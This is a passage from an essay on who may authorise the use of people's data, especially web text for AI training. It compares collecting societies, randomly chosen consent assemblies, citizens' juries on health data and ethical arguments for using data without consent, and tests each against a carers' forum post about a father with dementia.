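The woman who wrote about her father on the carers' forum owns the copyright in her post, but she could not have joined the Anthropic class, because a forum post has no ISBN and hardly anyone registers the copyright in one. A collective licence for web text could include her. If developers paid $1 billion for a corpus of ten trillion tokens and the money were divided by length, a post of 400 tokens would earn four cents, far less than it would cost to find her. It would make more sense to spend the money on behalf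 of a group, for example on running carers' forums. Nordic collecting societies similarly spend some of their licence income on grants to authors.

A collecting society would also give most people in a corpus stronger representation than they have now. It can demand figures from a developer, take the developer to court and negotiate for people who don't know it is doing so. But it is not neutral, because its board answers to members, many of them professional writers and publishers, and it earns nothing when it refuses a licence. It is poorly placed to defend the interests of a woman who would have preferred to keep her post out of every model.

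Copyright does not protect people who appear in someone else's writing. If a man's memoir about his sister's drug addiction was on the Anthropic list, he and his publisher share about $3,000. His sister gets no money and no vote, and he could license the book for training against her wishes. A licence would make her position slightly worse, because the developer could use the text with more confidence.

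Copyright protects the dead better than data protection law does, but only if they wrote something. In most countries an author's heirs inherit the copyright, which lasts for decades after the author's death, usually 70 years in Europe and the United States. If the daughter had copied one of her father's letters into her post, his heirs would own the copyright in the letter, and a collecting society could license it and pay them. But nobody owns the facts about his illness, so a society could not block their use by refusing a licence.

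## Consent assemblies: randomly chosen citizens deciding for others

A collecting society answers to authors, so it has little reason to represent a man whose daughter wrote about his illness. A randomly chosen panel of the public might do better, because it would include people whom others have photographed or written about. Kyi and colleagues propose letting such panels, which they call consent assemblies, grant or refuse consent for everyone else, though so far this is only a design.

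The design borrows from citizens' assemblies, in which randomly selected people study a question, discuss it and make recommendations. Ireland has used them for abortion and same-sex marriage, and France for climate policy. The OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, had counted 716 assemblies and similar panels by 2023, according to Pope (2026), in *Why isn't everyone doing this?*

### From request to decision

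A consent assembly would go through these steps:

1. A company or a regulator submits a written request. It describes what the company wants to do with the data, why, and how this could affect people.
2. A neutral organiser, such as the national data protection authority, invites a random sample of the population. Citizens' assemblies usually send out 10,000 to 30,000 invitations.
3. A lottery among the volunteers picks the members, typically 30 to 200 people who match the population in age, gender, income and so on. Kyi and colleagues would also balance the panel by attitudes to privacy. Politicians and people with a professional interest cannot serve.
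4. The members learn about the subject from the company, lawyers, engineers and campaigners. This can take anything from a day to several months.
5. They discuss the request in small groups and together, with a facilitator, and ideally negotiate terms with the company. They consider a purpose, such as measuring the effect of advertisements, because a separate assembly for every company would be unmanageable. They can then set different rules for, say, hospitals and shops.
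6. They accept the request, accept it with conditions, or refuse it. Kyi and colleagues suggest passing on only recommendations that at least 75% of the members support.
7. A new panel with different members meets if the technology or the law changes, or if the company returns with a revised proposal after a refusal.

The 75% threshold applies to refusing as well as to consenting, so a panel that splits 60 to 40 makes no decision, and the default determines whether the company may proceed. This lets 26% of the members stop a company that needs the panel's consent, or keep one going that may proceed until the panel refuses. Requiring consent seems like the right default for people who were never asked, but Kyi and colleagues don't specify one.

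They also set no limit on how often a company may ask again. Suppose 70% of the public would accept a proposal after hearing the arguments. If members decided independently, a panel of 50 would still reach 75% approval by chance more than one time in five. A company that put nearly the same proposal to three panels would have a slightly better than even chance of at least one approval. A waiting period between requests would help, as would a rule that each new panel must hear why the last one refused.

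### The start-up and the old photographs

Kyi and colleagues work through two imaginary cases. In the second, a start-up offers to pay several online platforms for photographs uploaded by their users, which it wants to use to train an image generator. The platforms would include only users who had once agreed to something like "sharing data with third parties". But those users did not know that image generators would exist, some have since deleted their accounts, and many of the photographs show other people who never agreed to anything. The platforms cannot work out whom to ask, and they request an assembly because they are worried about bad publicity and legal risk.

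The data protection authority surveys several thousand people and randomly invites some who have uploaded photographs to these platforms and some who have not. The second group represents people who appear in other users' pictures. The authority holds a separate assembly for women and racialised people, because AI systems have harmed them. Members question the start-up, the platforms and independent experts about how training works and what the model could produce. They then refuse consent, mainly because the original consent could not have covered a technology that users did not know about.

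The panel's refusal is fictional. It comes from speculative design, a method in which researchers imagine a future arrangement in detail to find out what it would require. An outside expert on citizens' assemblies checked that the procedure was realistic, but the researchers chose the outcome. A real panel might have agreed on condition that the start-up blurred every face. In the other imaginary case, about websites that track visitors to improve their design, the assembly agrees, subject to conditions.

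The imaginary members allow that the answer might differ for photographs uploaded since people learned about generative AI. That makes sense for the people who upload them, but a stranger in the background of a picture posted in 2026 has no more say than one in a picture from 2009, so the date should not affect the stranger's claim.

### How citizens' assemblies have worked

Members of citizens' assemblies usually agree. Kyi and colleagues cite a study in which three quarters of proposed policies had the support of over 90% of members, and nine in ten had over 70%. A 75% threshold would therefore seldom block a proposal. Agreement is this high partly because members rework a proposal until most of them can accept it. They have less room to do that if the question is simply whether a company may have the photographs.

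The paper also cites an experiment on privacy settings for household devices, in which participants agreed in 97.5% of the scenarios, taking just over three minutes on average. People who share a smart speaker can probably agree on its privacy settings quickly, but this is weak evidence about decisions to train an image generator on strangers' data.

Random invitations do not produce a random panel. Pope reports that response rates are very low, partly because few people have heard of citizens' assemblies. Organisers can correct for age or education, but people willing to spend several weekends discussing public policy may be unusual in other ways. Balancing the panel by attitudes to privacy is a good idea, but people who hate sharing personal information are unlikely to fill in an official questionnaire about their privacy views.

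*Policy Impact of the French Citizens' Convention for the Climate* (Averchenkova, Koehl and Smith, 2025) found that France had implemented 20% of the convention's recommendations and another 51% in modified form. The government preferred incentives to regulation and responded better to detailed proposals. That is a better record than critics had assumed, but a consent assembly would be of little use if a company could modify the assembly's conditions afterwards.

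Cost figures are scarce. NHS England's *National public engagement in the use of health and care data* mentions a budget of up to £2 million until March 2025, most of it for large public deliberations. A big AI developer could easily afford that, but most university research groups could not.

### Citizens' juries on health data

A citizens' jury is a smaller panel that usually meets for a few days. One jury in England changed how a study dealt with consent. Kapadi, Turner-Uaandja and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring Consent to Use Real-World Data in Lung Cancer Radiotherapy*, describe a two-day jury held in May 2022 for RAPID-RT, a study at a Manchester cancer hospital. The hospital was going to limit the dose of radiation to the top of the heart, and the researchers wanted to use patients' routine records to see whether this helped. The law did not require the researchers to ask patients,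 because they would receive only anonymised data.

The 24 jurors rated four options and could agree with more than one. At the start, 83% supported a simple form of opt-in consent and 67% supported full written consent. By the end, support had fallen to 42% and 46%, while 79% supported an opt-out. Half thought no further consent was necessary, the same as at the start. The jurors insisted that patients should hear about the study, preferably from a doctor or nurse, and have a real chance to refuse. The study adopted this "informed opt-out".

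The jury therefore got patients more than the law required, though less than most jurors had wanted on the first morning. Jurors may have changed their minds because they learned that the risk was low and that an opt-out would include a wider range of patients. The researchers, who gave talks and answered questions throughout, may also have influenced them. Two of the four discussion leaders were patients who belonged to the study team. Kapadi and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot rule out such influence. They recruited jurors through patient and community networks, not by lottery, and 71% were women.

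The jurors chose a way of letting each patient decide, and nobody had asked them to consent on the patients' behalf. This is possible only when patients are alive and come to the hospital.

Ipsos' *NHS AI Lab Public Dialogue on Data Stewardship* (2022) comes closer to the idea of a consent assembly. In four online workshops, 47 people compared ways of deciding who may use medical scans for AI research. One option was a representative group that would question each research team and recommend whether to give it access. Participants liked involving the public, and one compared it to a jury, but most wanted specialists in the group too. Some pointed out that a sample's choice is not each patient's choice.

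Some participants, including people from ethnic minorities, had a good reason to prefer a collective decision. AI researchers already have too little data about minorities, and more individual opt-outs could worsen the shortage. A panel that accepts or refuses for everyone would not skew the data in this way.

Understanding Patient Data (2026), a British programme that studies public attitudes to health data, more recently reviewed over 100 sources. It found that people want to influence and challenge the general direction of data use without having to judge every use. The review also warns that participants in deliberative research are typically unrepresentative of the population, and that organisations seldom evaluate what public involvement changes.

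AI training is a difficult subject for a panel to discuss. DARE UK's *A pilot public dialogue exploring views towards the development and use* (2026) reports on workshops with 22 people in Birmingham about AI trained on sensitive data in secure research systems. The conversation kept drifting to ChatGPT and similar products. According to *Let's talk AI*, a summary of the pilot, participants felt reassured about their own privacy by existing safeguards but still feared misuse of the data and the AI. A larger UK-wide deliberation was due to follow in 2026.

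The British health department is planning another. NHS England's *Health and Social Care Data Public Panel minutes and action notes* (2026) record that it will cover the use of NHS data for AI research, among other digital topics, with the main sessions in January and February 2027.

### Panels run with AI companies

Kyi and colleagues cite "alignment assemblies", run in collaboration with Anthropic and OpenAI, as a precedent for using panels in technology policy. In Anthropic's case, about 1,000 Americans proposed rules for a chatbot's behaviour online in 2023 and voted on each other's suggestions. Anthropic trained an experimental model on the result, and later added one principle from the exercise, about respect for disabled people, to the rules for its commercial models.

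This is evidence that a developer can turn public opinion into training instructions. It is a poor precedent for consent, because the participants discussed how an AI model should behave, not whose words the company could train it on. They also did not have days of briefing and debate, and the company could use as much or as little of the result as it liked.

### Whether the decision is consent

O'Neil describes consent as waiving a right. A panel member can waive her own right over her photographs, but being picked in a lottery does not entitle her to waive anyone else's. Kyi and colleagues answer that people already let others decide for them in elections and trade unions. That is true, but those arrangements do not rest on individual consent. A parliament may tax people who voted against the tax, even though they did not consent to it. Union members can also vote their officials out, which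 the public cannot do to a panel that has disbanded.

Kyi and colleagues accept that a group's decision may not reflect each person's preference, and may not be specific enough for the GDPR. They suggest that assemblies could instead recommend default settings that each person could accept or change. This would work well for someone with an account, but the consent would still be that person's own. They also suggest that legislators might one day make an assembly's decision a new legal ground for using data, which would be unnecessary if the decision already counted as consent.

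A well-chosen panel is probably better evidence of what absent people would have said than a company's guess. But if 80% of a representative panel says yes, the best estimate is that about 20% of the absent people would have said no. A more representative panel makes that estimate more reliable, so it is harder to claim that everyone the panel speaks for would have agreed.

An assembly's decision would be more accurately called public authorisation than consent. An ethics board that grants a consent waiver doesn't claim that the patients have consented, and an assembly wouldn't have to either. Its members would also be more representative of the public than those of most ethics boards.

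### Minorities, foreigners and the dead

Losing a vote is easier for people who took part than for absent people who would have refused consent, because those who took part had a chance to be heard. Pope describes a 2026 assembly in Lexington, Kentucky, which recommended a large pay rise for city councillors. One member, Shelly Kuhl, argued strongly against it and lost, but was still enthusiastic about the process because "I got to be heard".

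The minority may also have noticed something important. When a British health data programme held citizens' juries, Connected Health Cities reported that most members supported its plans, but others feared that using data to make the health service more efficient would lead to closures. A majority could address such a worry with a condition, such as forbidding that use, but a 75% rule lets the plan go ahead even if it doesn't.

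Kyi and colleagues reply that individuals should be able to opt out of the collective decision, and that groups with particular concerns could hold their own assemblies. Opting out would help only people who know they are in the dataset. Separate assemblies give vulnerable groups a proper hearing, but their decisions are hard to apply to a collection of photographs. If an assembly of women refuses and the general assembly accepts, the start-up would have to guess the sex of everyone in the pictures, and a wedding photograph showing both men and women would fall under both decisions. Letting either assembly block the whole request would be simpler, but a company would then find it much harder to get approval.

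The imagined assemblies are national. They would include foreign residents but not people living in other countries, whose photographs may also be on a platform. A German panel, for example, has no authority over a family in Kenya. Each country could decide about its own residents' data, but a developer often cannot tell where an anonymous user lived. If national panels disagreed, companies would also have a reason to train their models in countries whose panels had approved. The paper does not address this problem.

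Nor does it discuss the dead, who are not on any list of people to invite. Living members could still ask what someone who posted in 2009 had reason to expect, as the imaginary panel did. They also have a stake in the rule, since they will all leave data behind when they die. An organiser could add testimony from bereaved relatives and carers. This would give the father in the carers' forum post more attention than he gets now, but the members would be judging what is fair to people like him without knowing what he wanted.

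### Who briefs the panel

Most assembly members will arrive knowing little about AI training, so whoever explains it to them has a lot of influence. Kyi and colleagues recognise that companies may try to manipulate an assembly. They want a range of experts and an organiser with no stake in the outcome, such as a regulator or a privacy charity. They also cite research in which panel members saw through attempts by powerful organisations to frame an issue.

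That research is encouraging, but people can see through a slanted argument more easily than they can notice a missing fact. In AI training, often only the company knows in detail what is in the dataset and what the model has memorised. The OECD's *Innovative Citizen Participation and New Democratic Institutions* recommends that members be able to request additional information and that a team at arm's length from the authority run the process. In a consent assembly, the right to request information would need to include the power to make the company answer and to have an independent engineer inspect the data.

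Regulators are not always as neutral as the proposal assumes. Kyi and colleagues themselves mention that the British regulator has promised to relax its enforcement of consent rules for some online advertising. A privacy charity would lean the other way. Pressure can also come from members of the public. At the June 2026 meeting about the health department's planned deliberation, one panel member suggested focusing on benefits instead of leading with risks.

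To save time and money, Kyi and colleagues suggest meeting online, possibly with an AI moderator, and cite promising experiments. An AI moderator may be fine for most subjects, but in an assembly about AI training it would probably run on a model from a company with an interest in the outcome. The OECD recommends at least four full days in person, and human facilitators would add little to the cost of such a meeting.

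### Whether companies would have to comply

Citizens' assemblies mostly give advice. Under the proposal, a regulator or company that departs from a recommendation should explain why and consider holding another assembly. Kyi and colleagues hope assemblies can do more than advise, and suggest writing their decisions into GDPR codes of conduct monitored by an independent body, or into technical standards for the internet.

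They also argue that companies would gain from taking part, because an approved set of rules would spare them legal uncertainty and a default that allows some data collection is better for them than visitors who click "reject all". This is persuasive for websites that have to ask for consent anyway, but AI developers in Europe mostly rely on legitimate interests instead. A developer that requests an assembly might lose access to data it is already using, and a code of conduct wouldn't change that, because joining one is normally voluntary.

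RAPID-RT followed its jury's recommendation of an opt-out, but that suited the researchers because an opt-out keeps more patients in a study than an opt-in does. A better test would be whether a developer complied when a panel told it to leave out something valuable, such as every health forum. Without a law that makes the panel's approval a condition of training, the developer could publish its reasons for disagreeing and train on the forums anyway.

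## How the cases compare, and what could justify deciding for absent people

Nobody has yet held a consent assembly, so the last of the nine cases is only a plan. The other eight have track records, though some are short. The table compares all nine on five questions.

| Case | Who decides | Authority | Limits | Notice and refusal | Return and redress |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stroke registry and US waivers | An ethics board; in Ontario, regulations list the registry | Research rules or health privacy law | US waivers: minimal risk, one study, consent impracticable | US waivers: notice afterwards if the board thinks it appropriate | Better care for later patients |
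| PolyHeme | Ethics boards, after consulting residents | A federal rule | Life-threatening emergencies, prospect of direct benefit | Public meetings, a wristband, a right to leave the trial | Possibly better treatment |
| Iceland and Michigan | A parliament; a state health department | Election; state law | Broad health research | Opt-outs, with consent to research in Michigan since 2010 | Medical knowledge; lawsuits with opposite results |
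| HeLa, Havasupai, Te Hiku | The NIH Director, advised partly by relatives; researchers, until the tribe sued; a Māori broadcaster | Control of the data; kinship or membership gives a voice | From any biomedical research to uses that benefit Māori | Late or none, except for Te Hiku's volunteers | An acknowledgement; settlements; language tools |
| Foresight | NHS England and a research programme's board | Pandemic rules | Covid-19 research in a secure system | Opt-out for GP records only | Possibly better care; complaints to a regulator |
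| Data trusts (INSIGHT) | Hospitals, advised by a public board | Legal responsibility for the records | Eight criteria, applied to each request | National opt-out | Eye research; no right to sue the board as a beneficiary |
| Scraped web data | The developer, with regulators checking later | Legitimate interests | A balancing test | A website notice; objection on request | Use of the product; complaints to a regulator |
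| Settlements and collective licences | A court; a collecting society | Class-action rules; a statute | Past copying of listed books; the terms of a licence | Letters and advertisements; opt-out | About $3,000 a book before fees; licence fees |
| Consent assembly (proposed) | Randomly chosen citizens | None in law yet | Whatever conditions the panel sets | Public proceedings; an individual opt-out | Whatever the panel negotiates |

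### What the table shows

In most cases, the people closest to those in the data can give advice but don't make the decision. INSIGHT's patients, the Lacks relatives and the residents at the PolyHeme meetings could comment, but hospitals, the NIH Director and ethics boards decided. Te Hiku is the clearest exception, because it belongs to the community and holds the recordings.

Limits on what data may be used for tend to loosen as the number of people grows. An ethics board waives consent for one study with a written plan, whereas a developer relying on legitimate interests may have to describe little more than the kind of model it wants to build. Individual notice also becomes rarer as the number of people grows, but size isn't the whole explanation, since the Anthropic settlement had a list of owners to write to.

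When a project stopped, someone outside the approval process had usually objected: a teenager in Iceland, family doctors in England, members of a tribe in Arizona. This may make the official decision-makers look worse than they are, since a board that quietly turns down a bad study makes no news. But it suggests that people need a way to challenge a decision after it has been made.

Few of those deciding had to consider people who were not in the data. INSIGHT's board does ask whether a project will disadvantage any group. American ethics boards are not supposed to count the long-range effects of applying what researchers learn.

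*Clarifying how to deploy the public interest criterion in consent waivers* sorts the justifications for using someone's health data or tissue into four kinds: the person authorised it, the data are anonymous, the person benefits, or the use serves the public interest. People in a web corpus who cannot be reached have not authorised the use of their text. The text often contains names, so it often isn't anonymous. They also get no particular benefit from being included, because a chatbot is just as useful to people whose text was not used to train it. A developer therefore has to rely on the public interest or on someone else's authority to decide for them.

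### Small infringements and large benefits

Gelinas, Wertheimer and Miller (2016), in *When and Why Is Research without Consent Permissible?*, defend research without consent if it infringes no right of the participants, or if it infringes a right in a minor way and its expected social value outweighs the infringement. In both cases, getting consent must also be impracticable. Ethics boards find that condition unclear, and Laurijssen, van der Graaf and colleagues (2022), in *When is it impractical to ask informed consent?*, point out that academic writers also seem to mean different things by it.

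Porsdam Mann, Savulescu and Sahakian (2016) take a similar position on health records in *Facilitating the ethical use of health data for the benefit of society*. They argue that if patients have died, moved or failed to answer letters, researchers may use their records without consent when the benefits very significantly outweigh the likely harm. They make an exception for grave risks, such as in a study of people who have suffered extreme harassment, where a leak could reveal the victims' addresses to their harassers. A developer that copies the whole public web may well copy forums where such victims write.

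Ploug (2020) objects in *In Defence of informed consent for health record research* that leaks are only part of the harm. In studies that Ploug cites, 12% to 15% of patients withheld information from medical staff because they worried about privacy, and withholding information can lead to worse treatment. Research can also add to stigma even when nobody can identify anyone in the data. One study found that people with a body mass index between 30 and 40 cost the health service about €1,400 a year more than the average person, and someone could use that figure to argue for treating them less generously.

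But an obese patient who had kept her record out of that study would have suffered the same stigma. Such harm is a good reason to have somebody review the research, but a weaker reason to ask each patient for consent. Ploug hopes that people who foresee such harm will withhold consent and encourage others to do the same, but people who can't be reached can't do either.

Anyone who weighs benefits against infringements also has to count consistently. A developer can't weigh the whole value of a model against the small wrong done to one person, because it did the same thing to everyone else in the corpus. Suppose a model is worth $10 billion to society and the developer used the words of a billion people without asking. The benefit is then $10 per person, which has to outweigh the infringement against each of them.

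### A duty to contribute

Schaefer, Emanuel and Wertheimer (2009), in *The Obligation to Participate in Biomedical Research*, argue that people have a duty to take part in medical studies, which most people see as good but optional, like giving blood. They base the duty on medical knowledge being a public good. One person's use of it leaves just as much for everyone else, and it is impractical to stop anyone from benefiting. They argue that those who benefit should help to produce it, just as a driver should replace a worn-out catalytic converter to help keep the air clean, even though this doesn't reduce what other drivers have to do. People may decline for good reasons, such as a sincere religious belief, and nobody has to join every study.

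This is of limited help to an AI developer, because Schaefer and colleagues still require informed consent and a right to withdraw. If Robert has often lent Samantha his tools, she ought to lend him hers when he asks, but he still needs her consent to take them.

Mittelstadt, Benzler and colleagues (2018), in *Is there a duty to participate in digital epidemiology?*, go further for data that already exist. They consider researchers who search social media for signs of disease. Users might have a duty to share what they have already posted, and they can fulfil it simply by not objecting. The duty is strong when a threat is imminent and the research will plausibly help, and weak when neither is true. Mittelstadt and colleagues propose eight conditions as a guide to discussing each case:

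1. There is a strong public interest in preventing disease. Commercial interests are not enough.
2. The person's data will plausibly contribute to prevention.
3. The risks are minimal, and not much greater than if researchers left the data alone.
4. Sharing takes little or no effort.
5. The person broadly understands the public health purposes.
6. Researchers use as little identifiable data as possible.
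7. If the research could stigmatise or harm people, researchers have first discussed the risks with the affected community.
8. Researchers have a plan for limiting and repairing any harm.

A public health agency searching old carers' forums for signs of a dangerous drug side effect might meet most of these conditions. The daughter's 2009 post would be useful because it lists her father's drugs, though she had no idea anyone would use it this way. A company training a general-purpose chatbot would fail the first condition. Mittelstadt and colleagues also think that people should in principle always be able to refuse, even where the duty exists.

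Ploug accepts only an imperfect duty, which means that people should help others but may choose how. Someone who gives to famine relief has probably prevented harm with more certainty than someone whose record went into a study that found nothing. Schaefer and colleagues answer that good deeds in one area don't cancel duties in another, just as a large gift to charity doesn't excuse anyone from recycling. That is a fair answer when a trial is short of patients, and they cite an estimate that research needs at least 16 million more participants a year. But a developer with trillions of words can't easily claim to need one particular person's post.

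### What people would have agreed to

Doctors often treat an unconscious patient on the assumption that she would agree if she could. Sceptics object that an agreement nobody made cannot give permission. In *Hypothetical Consent and the Value(s) of Autonomy*, Enoch (2017) responds by separating two things people want from autonomy, sovereignty (having the final say) and nonalienation (roughly, that what happens to a person fits her own deep commitments). Hypothetical consent cannot give the patient a say, but if the doctor knows she is a devout Jehovah's Witness and withholds blood for that reason, the treatment at least fits her values.

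O'Neil discusses hypothetical consent as a limit on researchers. Some researchers skip consent because asking would cost too much, which could be true even if everyone would agree. Others skip it because they expect many refusals, or refusals that would skew the sample. O'Neil finds the second reason highly questionable because it depends on using people who would have refused. The Canadian stroke registry at least partly avoids this objection, since the missing patients had not necessarily refused.

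AI developers are in a weaker position, since most members of the public surveyed by Loakman and Lin opposed letting companies train freely without copyright holders' consent. But the question was about unrestricted training, and some of the same people might accept a narrower use on better terms. The daughter might have been glad to help a dementia helpline. Hypothetical consent can therefore support a particular use if there is evidence of what people think of it, but not a general permission to train.

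*Normative consent and authority* offers a way to do without such evidence. The idea is that a refusal has no effect if refusing would be wrong. Someone who was never asked has not refused anything, but on this view it may be enough that refusing would have been wrong if they had been asked. This is a theory of political authority. Applied to data, it would be only as strong as the duty to consent, and it is hard to see what the daughter would have done wrong by saying no to a chatbot company.

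### A loyal representative

Where someone cannot consent, a representative may be able to decide for them, but the conditions in medical research are demanding. *What do international ethics guidelines say in terms of the scope* lists a requirement that a legal representative take account of the person's earlier wishes and objections. A second condition is that comparably effective research cannot be done on people who can consent. If that condition applied to AI developers, they would have to show that text from people who had agreed to its use was not good enough.

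Several kinds of organisation offer to represent people collectively over their data. Duncan (2023), in *Data protection beyond data rights*, examines data trusts, cooperatives, unions and decentralised online organisations, and finds that people with a wide range of political views support them. These supporters want more of the value of pooled data to go back to the people it describes. But the organisations mostly work for their members, and they disagree about how to find out what members want. When people cannot be reached, even an honest representative may have no evidence of what they want.

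A representative can still insist that a company remove names, for example, without claiming to consent for anyone. Consenting for a stranger takes more authority than refusing, because consent gives up a right that refusal leaves intact. But refusing can also go against a person's wishes, since some of the dead would have wanted their records to help.

### Data about one person, used on another

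All of these arguments are about the people whose data a developer uses. Viljoen (2021), in *A Relational Theory of Data Governance*, argues that the law should also consider the people the results are used on. In her example, Adam is a former gang member who posts pictures of his tattoo on a site for enthusiasts and labels them as gang-related to help identify other members. A company buys the site and trains software on the pictures. Police then use the software to detain Ben, who has the same tattoo. Adam shared his pictures willingly and approves of this result.

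Viljoen calls the link between Adam and the company a vertical relation, and the link between Adam and Ben a horizontal one. Horizontal relations hold between two populations: P_collect, the people whose data the company collects (such as Adam), and P_use, the people on whom someone uses that data (such as Ben). Ben's interest is the same whoever supplied the pictures. If Adam withdrew his, the company could use those of another man with the same tattoo.

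Privacy law mostly gives rights to members of P_collect. Even if all of them gave perfect consent, nobody in P_use would have agreed to anything. In *Data Governance for a Society of Equals*, Viljoen gives the example of a genetic test, where the customer's consent also exposes her relatives. Refusing doesn't fully protect people either. Duncan notes that companies can infer a person's preferences from people who resemble them. If the daughter kept her post out of a corpus, a model could still learn from other carers' posts how families like hers behave.

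Waldman (2021), in *The Data Economy is Political*, agrees that individual rights do not deal adequately with these harms, and adds that companies' internal compliance programmes don't either. Viljoen's approach does let the group overrule the individual, which might worry a critic. But under a system of individual rights, Adam in effect decided for Ben, who had no vote.

### Authority through democratic law

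Viljoen proposes governing data democratically. She compares two imaginary organisations that record when each household drinks, washes or waters its herbs. Watercorp is a company that might sell this data to insurers. Waterorg is a public authority that wants to share water fairly in a drought. If consent were all that mattered, the two would look much the same. Viljoen thinks Waterorg's collection could be legitimate even if it were compulsory, as long as the institution properly represents the interests of everyone affected. If too many households withheld their data, the authority could not plan well, and the driest and poorest districts would probably suffer most.

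People already accept compulsory taxes on this basis, but Ploug argues that health data are different. A medical record is personal and contributes directly to a particular piece of research, whereas money reveals nothing about the person who paid it, and nobody can predict what a particular payment will do. Ploug concludes that individuals should choose what their records are used for.

Only half of this objection applies to a web corpus. A post is still personal, but one post among billions has about as little traceable effect on a model as one person's tax has on a hospital. Taxpayers can also vote out the government that spends their money, whereas a company that trains on their posts answers to its shareholders. A law that let companies take the data without conditions would therefore resemble a tax that private firms collect and keep. Parliament could bring it closer to an ordinary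 tax by limiting how companies use the data and demanding something in return.

### Testing the arguments on powerful models

An open-ended purpose makes the benefits and harms of using data hard to weigh. A board can estimate the value of a stroke registry because it has the registry's plan, but a developer often does not know what its customers will do with a general-purpose model. It is just as hard to say whether someone would have agreed to a use that nobody has described. Democratic law and representation work a little better in this situation, because a legislature or trustee can at least list forbidden uses.

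Private profit mainly affects the duty to contribute. Schaefer and colleagues think companies can produce public goods. Drug patents expire, and everyone can know what a drug does even while it is patented. But a developer can keep its model behind a subscription and its methods secret, so outsiders get much less of a public good. A model that anyone can download is closer to a public good, but the developer cannot recall it. This kind of release therefore gives the strongest support for a duty to contribute, but makes mistakes hardest to correct.

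The hardest problem for democratic authority is that the people in the corpus live all over the world. A parliament can regulate a company on its territory, partly for the benefit of foreigners, but that does not give it a mandate to grant permission on behalf of people abroad. Governments could agree on common rules by treaty, but many people in the corpus cannot vote in their own countries either.

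A worldwide population also includes people whom the model makes worse off. Schaefer and colleagues think people owe participation only if it burdens them less than they benefit from research overall. They expect even poor people to meet this condition, because new treatments eventually get cheaper. A translator whose clients replace her with a model trained on her translations might not meet it, in which case the argument implies that she owes the developer nothing.

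Schaefer and colleagues insist on a right to withdraw, and the medical guidelines require researchers to respect dissent. Developers cannot reliably remove one person's data from a trained model, so they can honour an objection properly only if it comes before training. The argument from small infringements does not depend on withdrawal, but if nobody can reverse the decision, whoever makes it should want better evidence that the harm is small.

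Even a perfectly loyal representative can agree to terms that harm people outside the data. A trustee for carers has to put carers first, so she might accept good terms from a company whose model will put other people out of work. Someone weighing social value could consider that job loss, if the rules allow it. Democratic lawmaking represents outsiders from the start, at least when they live in the country that makes the law.

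### Whether anyone should build the model

If every author in a corpus had signed a consent form, the developer would not wrong them by using their text, but it might still do wrong by building the model, for example if the model would help people make weapons. O'Neil makes the related point that volunteers who agree to join a worthless study don't release publicly funded researchers from their duty to taxpayers not to waste money. Consent may also not cancel a duty not to expose someone to serious danger for a trivial reason.

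Conversely, software that detects falls in nursing homes may be well worth having, but its developer could still wrong the residents by taking recordings of them without permission.

Permission to use data is therefore separate from permission to build a model, and different people have a claim to decide each. Writers have a special claim over their own words. Everyone whom a model could seriously harm has a claim over whether it should exist, and having written some of the training data doesn't give anyone a larger say in that decision.

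Withholding data permissions would be an unreliable way to restrain the development of dangerous models, even though developers cannot train without data. A developer that loses one forum can turn to another or buy a licence, and leaving out carers' posts is unlikely to make a model much safer. The decision would also fall to people chosen for other work. A collecting society knows how to price a licence, and INSIGHT's board knows how to judge a request for eye scans. Approval from either is no evidence that anyone has asked whether the finished model will be safe.

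### The 2009 forum post under each mechanism

Suppose a company wants to train a general-purpose chatbot on the daughter's post. Few of the mechanisms would actually have authority over this use, but if each did, most would probably allow it, and several would require the names to be removed first. None would normally require anyone to decide whether the company should build the chatbot.

An ethics board applying the US conditions would probably find minimal risk and accept that nobody can practicably trace a woman who deleted her account. It would also have to ask whether the company needs identifiable information. The company does not need the father's first name or town to train a chatbot, so the board could approve an edited version. No board member would be responsible for representing the daughter, and she would be told only if the board thought a notice appropriate.

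If the company had to consult a community first, it would presumably invite carers. They might ask the company to leave out the night when the father failed to recognise his daughter. The board could listen and still approve the full post. Carers would also represent the daughter better than her father, since people with advanced dementia are unlikely to come to a public meeting.

A parliament could permit training on old posts and specify what must be removed first. Going by the Icelandic judgment, the statute would need definite rules, because a first name, a town and a list of drugs may together identify one man. Elected members would represent the daughter if she lived in their country. She could perhaps object to the use of her father's details if his illness might be hereditary. If it was not, his story would have little protection beyond the statute.

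Leaving the decision to the family is awkward here, because the relative deciding would be the daughter who published the story. She could refuse on her father's behalf, but he never had the chance to tell her whether he minded. A brother who hated the post would have no clear way to overrule her. If nobody can find her, there may be no other relative who knows the post exists.

Under an arrangement like Foresight's, the forum's operator would be in the position of the family doctors, holding information that people had supplied for a particular purpose. It could reasonably object that its members wrote to support one another. Approved researchers might train a tool for dementia clinics inside a secure system, but a public chatbot would have to be released outside it. A story is also harder to pseudonymise than a list of medical codes, because a neighbour might recognise the events of that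 night even with the names removed.

Trustees with a legal duty to the daughter could refuse permission, or they could demand that the company remove the names, rule out advertising, and set money aside in case she turned up. Her father would need a separate trustee, because her interest in telling the story might conflict with his interest in keeping it private. An advisory board like INSIGHT's could recommend the same terms, but the forum's operator would be free to ignore its advice.

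Under the legitimate interests test, the company itself decides. It would publish a notice, try to filter out health information and wait for objections. If the filter caught the post, as the EU regulators expect in their draft, the father would be better protected than under most of the other mechanisms. If it didn't, nobody would speak for the daughter unless a regulator happened to check. Data protection law would generally not cover her father if he had died before the crawler collected the post.

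A class settlement like Anthropic's would not cover the post, and the daughter would keep a right to sue that is worth very little. A collective licence would let the company use the whole post, including the names, for a few cents. The collecting society would represent her as an author but would not represent her father.

A consent assembly would probably include a few people whose relatives have written about them online, so someone might raise the father's side. Under the design by Kyi and colleagues, the members might accept carers' posts for health uses only, or with the names removed. But they would be deciding about a huge number of posts at once. If they approved a use that the daughter would have refused, she could still opt out, but only if she heard about the decision, 17 years or more after she wrote the post.
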